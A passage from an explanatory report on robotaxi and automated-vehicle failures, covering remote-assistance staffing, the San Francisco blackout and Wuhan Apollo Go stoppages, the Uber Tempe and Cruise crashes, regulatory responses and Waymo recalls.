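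Even a low error rate could produce many mistakes in a large fleet. Suppose remote workers answer one question for every four Waymo rides, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. At 400,000 rides a week, they would give 100 wrong answers. Most would probably be harmless, such as a wrong answer about whether a seat was clean.

Waymo argued, reasonably, that the number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, since so many requests resolve themselves. That objection does not apply to the number of answers that changed what a car did, or to the share of those answers that reviewers later judged wrong. Waymo logs every interaction, so it could probably calculate both.

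### The Senate inquiry and the rules that followed

Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026. The companies' answers showed large differences in staffing and delay.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
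| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, except for the unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

Training and working hours also vary by company. Motional's training takes about 60 days. Waymo certifies workers separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

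Waymo's overseas staff drew the most criticism. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Carter (2026), a Republican member of the House of Representatives, had already urged the Department of Transportation to investigate remote staff based abroad. Waymo replied to Markey that it trains these workers in local road rules and reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the United States.

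The worker who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the one documented case, though there are good reasons to ask whether someone who learned to drive abroad knows American school bus law. Better auditing might not have prevented the error. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited Waymo's remote assistance and found that it followed the industry's best practice.

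Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that the industry was "in urgent need of federal oversight" and asked the agency to investigate. School Bus Fleet reported that he was also working on legislation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted sooner, updating its rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026). Its *Order to Adopt* separates remote driving from remote assistance much as the companies do, so the worker in Michigan would count as an assistant. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though without full control. The Austin incident supports this argument because the worker's answer led directly to the violation.

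For test vehicles, California now requires remote drivers to have a state permit and to have held a driving licence for at least three years. Remote assistants need training for each type of request and "a valid driver's license", though the rule does not explicitly require an American one. They must also be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. A company that tests without anyone in the driver's seat has to report its average and maximum delays and describe how it tested that its operations can cope with them.

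None of this applied to the four events described here, which all happened in Texas. California's section on remote assistants would also have allowed Waymo to send the same prompt, because it does not cover how software should phrase a question or how much evidence the software needs before a stopped car drives on.

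## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and waited for remote workers, who could not keep up with the requests and answered too late. In Austin, the problem had been a remote worker's wrong answer to one car. On 31 March 2026, about 100 cars belonging to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in live traffic lanes in Wuhan.

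### Five hours without trouble, then a backlog

Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the reply.

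The fullest chronology is in Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. According to the filing, some traffic signals were dark by noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for the next five hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

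One passenger's car kept moving through quieter streets, then stopped a minute from his destination at a busy junction where many people were crossing. He tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked home (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*).

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. The count includes stops with ordinary causes, such as traffic jams, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and others misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to give the number, calling it a trade secret.

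The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least three stopped cars that directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor finally got through by contacting the company's executives.

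### How the queue grows

The numbers in this example are invented, because Waymo has not published how long a confirmation takes or how many of its roughly 70 remote workers on duty were free to give one.

Suppose ten workers answer confirmation requests about dark signals, each answer takes 30 seconds, and each car drives for 20 minutes on average before it needs a confirmation. The workers can answer 20 requests a minute. When requests arrive faster than that, the backlog grows by the difference every minute. A new request waits for all those ahead of it, so its wait in minutes is the backlog divided by 20.

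| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute | Backlog after 10 minutes | Backlog after 20 minutes | Wait for a new request after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Almost none |
| 440 | 22 | 20 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 600 | 30 | 100 | 200 | 10 minutes |

Every car in the table behaves the same way. The confirmation check would work well in a test with one car, or even 200, but it leaves a fleet of 600 stopped in the road.

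The table uses a constant request rate, but a waiting car sends no new requests, so the backlog grows more slowly as more cars stop. With 600 cars, it levels off at about 200 stopped cars, a third of the fleet, because the 400 still moving send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the workers can answer. The backlog may be larger on real streets, since a stopped car can block others, which then send requests too.

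The company could keep up with requests from 600 cars by using 15 workers instead of ten, or by halving the number of requests without adding staff. Acting early also matters, because if requests fall to ten a minute when 200 cars are already waiting, the workers need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

The real overload may not have involved many requests. Seven thousand crossings in 11 hours is an average of about 11 a minute, and only some of them needed a confirmation, though the evening peak was probably much higher. Most of the 70 workers may have been unavailable, either because they were busy with cars in other cities or because Waymo had not certified them for this type of question.

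### Was it the cars or the company?

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, when its fleet was smaller, and was now refining them to match its current scale. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo could not handle so many requests at once.

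*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, considered three explanations for the jams before Waymo published its own. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless links, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the third explanation best. Smith warned that poor sorting can cause much longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. He also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars stand in a line and the workers answer the last one first, it still can't move until the first car does.

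The strict test of cause gives a mixed result. The learned model's uncertainty contributed, because no check by workers would have been needed if the model had been certain about every dark junction. But that uncertainty did little harm while workers replied promptly. Waymo decided to require the check, how to staff it and when to suspend the service, so the stoppage was mainly an operations failure.

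Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told city supervisors that the company did not immediately cancel trips because it wanted to get riders to their destinations. Waymo also said that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic. These are fair reasons for finishing trips already under way, but Waymo could have stopped taking new bookings without stranding anyone.

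### What Waymo changed

Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they need. SFCTA reports that the company introduced a system for prioritising problems and gave its hotline staff more training. Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

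The regional mark is probably the most useful of these changes because it reduces demand before a queue can form. But it must be kept up to date. If it stays in place after the power returns, a car might be more likely to mistake a working signal for a dark one when glare or a lorry hides the lamp.

Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, this time because of crowds and heavy traffic, so an alert for dark signals would not have helped. More than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped city shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Waymo said that some cars' batteries had died in the jam, as KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reported. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said that the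 cars travel in long lines and that if the first is confused, the rest stop moving too.

### What the Wuhan police said, and what others inferred

At 8:57 p.m., Wuhan police began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some were in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

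The next day, police gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. A traffic officer gave the figure of at least 100 cars in a video published by a Chinese news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later Chinese article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, puts the number at 80 to 100 and mentions several rear-end collisions.

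Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped on an elevated section of a ring road, and a trip that usually takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours, according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. Another passenger said that the system repeatedly cut off calls from the car's emergency button and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, 凤凰网 reported in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

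"System failure" could describe almost any fault. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than had a driving software failure. The passengers' accounts partly support this. After about half an hour, an automated message in Lu's car gave the cause as a "network issue". Another passenger's screen showed a driving system abnormality, but customer service blamed the network, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

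The article that puts the number of cars at 80 to 100 also states as fact that a lost connection was the cause, but it names no source. A communication failure is the most likely explanation on this evidence, though a central fault could also have sent the cars a bad command or made them fail a self-check. Any of these would be a software-process or operations failure under the test of cause.

An official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. FintecDaily wrote in September that Apollo Go had still not explained the cause or its repairs.

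### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one event disables several machines that would otherwise fail at different times. Suppose each of 100 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down in any hour. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that five or more cars break down in the same hour is about one in 14 million. But if all 100 cars depend on a server that fails once in 10,000 hours, they will all stop at once about every 14 months.

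Such failures are hard to recover from, even when they do not increase the total number of breakdowns. If each of the 100 cars breaks down independently once every 1,000 hours, the fleet has one breakdown every ten hours on average, and a crew that can clear two cars an hour has plenty of time. If all 100 cars break down together once every 1,000 hours, the total is the same, but the crew needs 50 hours to clear the streets.

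Robotaxis in a fleet share software, maps, central computers, mobile networks and remote workers, so one problem can affect many cars at once. In San Francisco the problem began outside the fleet, when traffic signals went dark, and it led to a stoppage because the cars relied on the same pool of remote workers. Human drivers faced the same dark signals, but each could decide alone when to cross. In Wuhan the problem was probably inside Baidu's system.

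Ordinary safety statistics can miss the danger of a stopped fleet. Waymo told the San Francisco supervisors that its cars had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the city. That figure is a strong argument for the cars' driving, but it does not include delays to ambulances caused by stopped robotaxis. Koopman asked what would have happened if the emergency had been an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

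### Why stopping in the lane can be a poor choice

Stopping in the lane is the simplest minimal risk condition, and it is sometimes the right one. A car with failing brakes, for example, should stop in its lane rather than drive on to find a better place. A controlled stop is also much safer than the uncontrolled roll of Pony.ai's car in Fremont. On a slow street, other drivers can usually see a stationary car in time to go around it.

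Drivers on a fast road may not have time to avoid a stopped robotaxi. Suppose a driver is following a lorry at 80 km/h, and the lorry changes lanes to reveal a stopped robotaxi 50 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 33 metres before it begins to slow. Even with hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, it hits the robotaxi at about 60 km/h. The robotaxi's passengers must also choose between staying in a car that others might hit and walking through traffic.

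Whether stopping is safe also depends on how many other cars stop at the same time. One stopped car leaves room for a tow truck, but 100 can block the roads that tow trucks need.

Smith has argued for four years that the engineering standard for driving automation should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under the standard, a level 4 system can handle its own failures without a human driver, while a level 3 system relies on a person who is ready to take over. Smith thinks a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs in level 3.

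A car that loses only its data link still has working sensors, steering and brakes, so it could drive slowly to the roadside or, on an elevated road without a shoulder, to the next exit. Zhu said the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded, so apparently it could still drive and lacked only an instruction.

When a server stops responding, a car may be unable to tell whether this is a harmless network fault or the first sign of a problem that also affects the driving software. Continuing would be dangerous in the second case, so the car needs self-checks that can distinguish a lost connection from a fault in its own driving system, and a separate response for each.

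### How regulators responded

China stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles in April 2026, according to unnamed people quoted in another Bloomberg report, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities. Three national agencies met officials from the cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety monitoring. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan also stopped, but its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs continued as normal.

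Bloomberg's sources said in July that authorities had gradually lifted the freeze on permits after an industry-wide review finished in late June. Apollo Go was taking passengers again in three Wuhan districts by early August, though FintecDaily found that some customers could not get a car. In October, the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

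A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to cope by itself when its communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This would address the suspected weakness in the Wuhan stoppage, the cause of which remains undisclosed. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), the authorities have also proposed a road safety law with specific duties for makers of autonomous vehicles.

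In May 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) compared China with the United States, which had no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles. A bill that Kevin Mullin, a congressman from California, announced in July would cover hotlines and training for emergency workers.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The rules also let local officials close an area to robotaxis electronically, and companies must then direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) reports that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, which was three days before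 the fireworks jam.

Answering the phone quickly would have spared San Francisco's dispatcher 53 minutes on hold, but it would not by itself have freed the cars. A car that is waiting for a remote worker or boxed in by other stopped cars may also be unable to leave a closed area. Two other provisions address the cause more directly. Companies must now report when their vehicles become immobilised, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. The reports could help the DMV choose a limit, but a safe fleet size also depends on how many remote workers are available in an emergency, and Waymo would not give the supervisors that number.

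## Uber 2018 and Cruise 2023: when perception and organisation both failed

The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan had little to do with how well the cars recognised the road. Two earlier accidents are harder to classify because, in each, the driving software misjudged a pedestrian and the company had removed protections that might have compensated for the mistake. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street.

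Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora in 2020, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The 2018 and 2023 crashes are weak evidence of how well current software recognises pedestrians, but investigators documented them in unusual detail.

### Tempe: an object that kept changing

Uber's vehicle was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a test route, with one safety driver aboard, when a 49-year-old woman began pushing a bicycle across a 45 mph road at night. There was no crosswalk, but street lamps lit the area.

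The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. According to the timeline in the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
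|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
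| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

Uber had designed the software to predict an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects of that type, but to discard those positions each time the object's label changed. The software could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it usually treated the pedestrian as stationary. Two positions a second apart would have shown something moving towards the SUV's lane at walking pace.

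Keeping the positions might not have been enough, however. When the software labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would follow her lane instead of crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

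The NTSB does not say which parts of the software were learned. Object recognition presumably was, but the rule that erased an object's history looks like an ordinary design decision.

### A second without emergency braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed emergency braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay for whenever avoiding a collision required unusually hard or sudden braking, because it worried that false alarms would make its vehicles brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the software did not alert the driver when the delay began.

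Once that second had passed, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

Without the delay and the rule against braking to soften an impact, the SUV would still have hit her. The recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from her when the delay began, and Uber also limited how quickly deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed. Under that limit, braking immediately would have led to an impact at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Under the limit of 20 that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, giving her a much better chance of survival.

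The Volvo had its own emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

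### The safety driver and her employer

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the SUV was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time.

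Uber banned phones and had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even these occasional checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year, which should have suggested that violations were common.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and the company could test more vehicles with one person in each. The second person had mainly taken notes, but could also have spotted a hazard or told the driver to put the phone away. The division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

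People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as it improves. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. The Uber driver had already completed the same route 73 times with the software in control.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her ...". It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

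The board left the changing classifications and the braking delay out of its probable cause, although it criticised the software's limits and emergency braking elsewhere in the report. The death is an operations failure according to the official finding but a model failure under the working test of cause, because a model that had recognised the woman and predicted her path would have prevented the crash.

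Prosecutors also held the driver responsible. They decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The table estimates what would have happened if each contribution had been absent and everything else had stayed the same.

| Type | Contribution | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | The software never recognised a pedestrian | Crash probably prevented |
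| Coded | Each new label erased her past positions | Uncertain, because the software also expected her to follow the lane |
| Coded | The software delayed emergency braking and would not brake hard to soften an impact | A slower but still dangerous impact |
| Coded | Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking | Crash probably prevented |
| Procedural | The safety driver watched her phone | Crash probably prevented |
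| Managerial | Uber removed the second crew member | Crash possibly prevented |
| Managerial | Uber rarely checked its drivers and had no safety management | Crash possibly prevented, if checks had stopped the phone use |

### San Francisco: two impacts and a wrong diagnosis

The main account of the Cruise accident is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm representing Cruise and GM. Cruise (2024) filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission. The report includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two documents into a single timeline and was more critical of Cruise.

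At about 9:29 p.m., a woman entered a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the lane of an approaching, empty Cruise car and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car's software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other.

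The woman landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software had tracked her only intermittently since the Nissan hit her, and it did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact. The car struck her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have kept the Cruise car from hitting the pedestrian. She landed at that moment, so the car would have had to react instantly. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so if the software had treated that collision as a reason to brake, it would have had about two seconds to issue the command. This makes it hard to accept Exponent's conclusion that the second impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first. Its claim that a human driver would probably have hit her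 too is more convincing, because people often need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on the severity and location of the impact. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The software located the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was so low and close to the car that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software concluded that something had hit the side of the car.

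The wrong diagnosis should still have been harmless, because the car was already in the outermost lane. But the stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car pulled forward, dragging the woman underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car stopped because the pedestrian's body had made a wheel slip, and the car's self-checks treated the slip as a loss of normal control. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, but the software never identified them.

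Pulling over was meant to get the car out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition. That would have been the better response for the cars that stopped on Wuhan's elevated roads, and Cruise had been heavily criticised for robotaxis that blocked streets. But a car that has just hit someone needs a different rule from one that has lost its data link, because it may not have located the person, whereas a car without a data link can usually still detect whether the road beside it is clear.

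Cruise's remote workers, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again. One later recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet, and another that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team had seen. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the dragging could have been prevented entirely if the car had simply waited a few seconds for these workers, or if it had carried a safety driver.

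| Type | Contribution | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | The prediction model let the car speed up towards a pedestrian | First impact by the Cruise car slower or avoided |
| Learned, probably with coded parts | The software lost track of her after the Nissan hit her | Dragging prevented; the impact possibly less severe |
| Coded | The software ignored possible collisions between other road users | Impact possibly avoided, if the car had braked early |
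| Coded | The car could move after a collision without human approval | Dragging prevented |
| Procedural | The stored map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane | Dragging probably prevented |
| Managerial | Cruise operated without a safety driver | Dragging probably prevented |
| Managerial | Cruise did not tell regulators about the dragging | No change to her injuries, but less risk to others |

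### A video without an explanation

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. Cruise met the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's DMV that day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and answer any questions, without raising the dragging themselves. In three meetings that day, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. Police, fire and transport officials in San Francisco saw it clearly and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Journalists saw a shorter version that left out the dragging.

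Cruise left the dragging out of both the report it had to send NHTSA within one day and its ten-day report, and a bad connection cannot explain omissions from written reports. A paralegal with little supervision had drafted the first report, but Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a draft narrative without the dragging. Cruise first included it in the 30-day report, on 2 November.

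Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude, and described executives as fixated on correcting news stories that failed to mention the Nissan. But the firm interviewed no regulators, and Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Cruise's admission to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

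The omission was an operational failure as well as a legal one, because regulators use such reports to decide whether the rest of a fleet is safe. Cruise kept its other cars operating with the same collision software for three weeks after the accident, until the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Any of them could have misread another collision in the same way. On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded to a collision.

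Communication within Cruise was also poor. On the night of the accident, a contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood behind the car, but they did not reach senior managers in time to inform their first response. Cruise initially classified the accident as minor, and an employee said that the response team abandoned its written plan because it was "too manually intensive". A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

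### Penalties and later changes

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune reported in January 2024 that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. Cruise later paid $112,500 in a settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission, a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums were small for GM, and losing the permits and the public's confidence did far more damage. When GM gave up the robotaxi service, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

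Uber stopped all road tests the day after the Tempe crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop with a speed limit of 25 mph. It put two people in each vehicle again and installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It changed the frequency of its own radars so it could leave Volvo's emergency braking on. The new software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, an updated version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

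Many robotaxis now operate without a safety driver, which removes the risk of a bored supervisor but also means that nobody in the car can correct a mistake. Cruise's first report to NHTSA was due within a day. Companies now have five days, which gives them more time to establish the facts and so less excuse for omitting them. California now also requires that remote assistants be able to stop a test vehicle. In the Cruise accident, this could only have shortened the dragging, because the car was moving before anyone had connected.

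### Why a single cause is misleading

Exponent concluded that the root cause of the dragging was the car's misdiagnosis of the collision as a side impact, but wrote that the accident as a whole was too complex for a single root cause. Quinn Emanuel emphasised that the accident would never have happened without the Nissan's driver. That is true, but many of the faults in Cruise's software and procedures were also necessary for the dragging to happen.

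The same problem makes it impossible to assign each cause a percentage of the Tempe crash. Better recognition, Volvo's automatic braking or an attentive driver would each probably have prevented it alone. If each is fully credited with preventing the death, the total is at least 300%. Crediting only one leaves out two other protections that would probably have worked.

A single label for an accident's cause is a poor guide to what a company should repair first. Uber could restore a second crew member much sooner than it could build software that recognised every pedestrian, even though the software's mistake came first. Cruise could have programmed its cars to stay put after hitting someone without solving the harder problem of detecting a person underneath. A single label can still help courts, which have to decide whether a particular person broke the law, and it makes hundreds of accidents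 easier to count.

Relying on hindsight also weakens the removal tables. Before the crash, Uber had a real technical reason to disable Volvo's brakes, and Cruise had a real reason to clear its cars from busy streets. But neither company needed to foresee the exact accident to know that its software would sometimes be wrong about a pedestrian. A count should therefore record every contributing factor, as with the crane collisions in Tolleson, even when the official finding gives only one probable cause.

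## How often the driving software itself is the cause

Waymo recalled its robotaxis five times between December 2025 and November 2026. One recall was for passing stopped school buses, one for entering a flooded road, two for driving into closed freeway lanes, and one for mishandling a police officer's directions at a junction. All five concerned how the cars drove, which makes them the best evidence against the idea that accidents with automated vehicles mostly come from old commands, wrong files and skipped checks.

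### The school bus recall

Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but also had to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. These aims sometimes conflicted when the software of a car that had stopped for a bus wrongly calculated that the car was in the way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

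The rule about priority vehicles existed before the fault, which began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A learned model was probably at fault, because Waymo has said elsewhere that a learned component makes such predictions. The recall report, however, does not describe any part of the software as learned. Under the strict test of cause, this is a model failure, because a correct prediction would have kept the car where it was.

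Waymo's school bus fault was also a regression, an error introduced by a new software version, like the altitude error in Amazon's drones at Pendleton. If engineers had replayed recordings of earlier school bus stops through the new version, they might have seen the cars drive on. Waymo has not said which tests it ran before the release, so inadequate testing may have contributed too.

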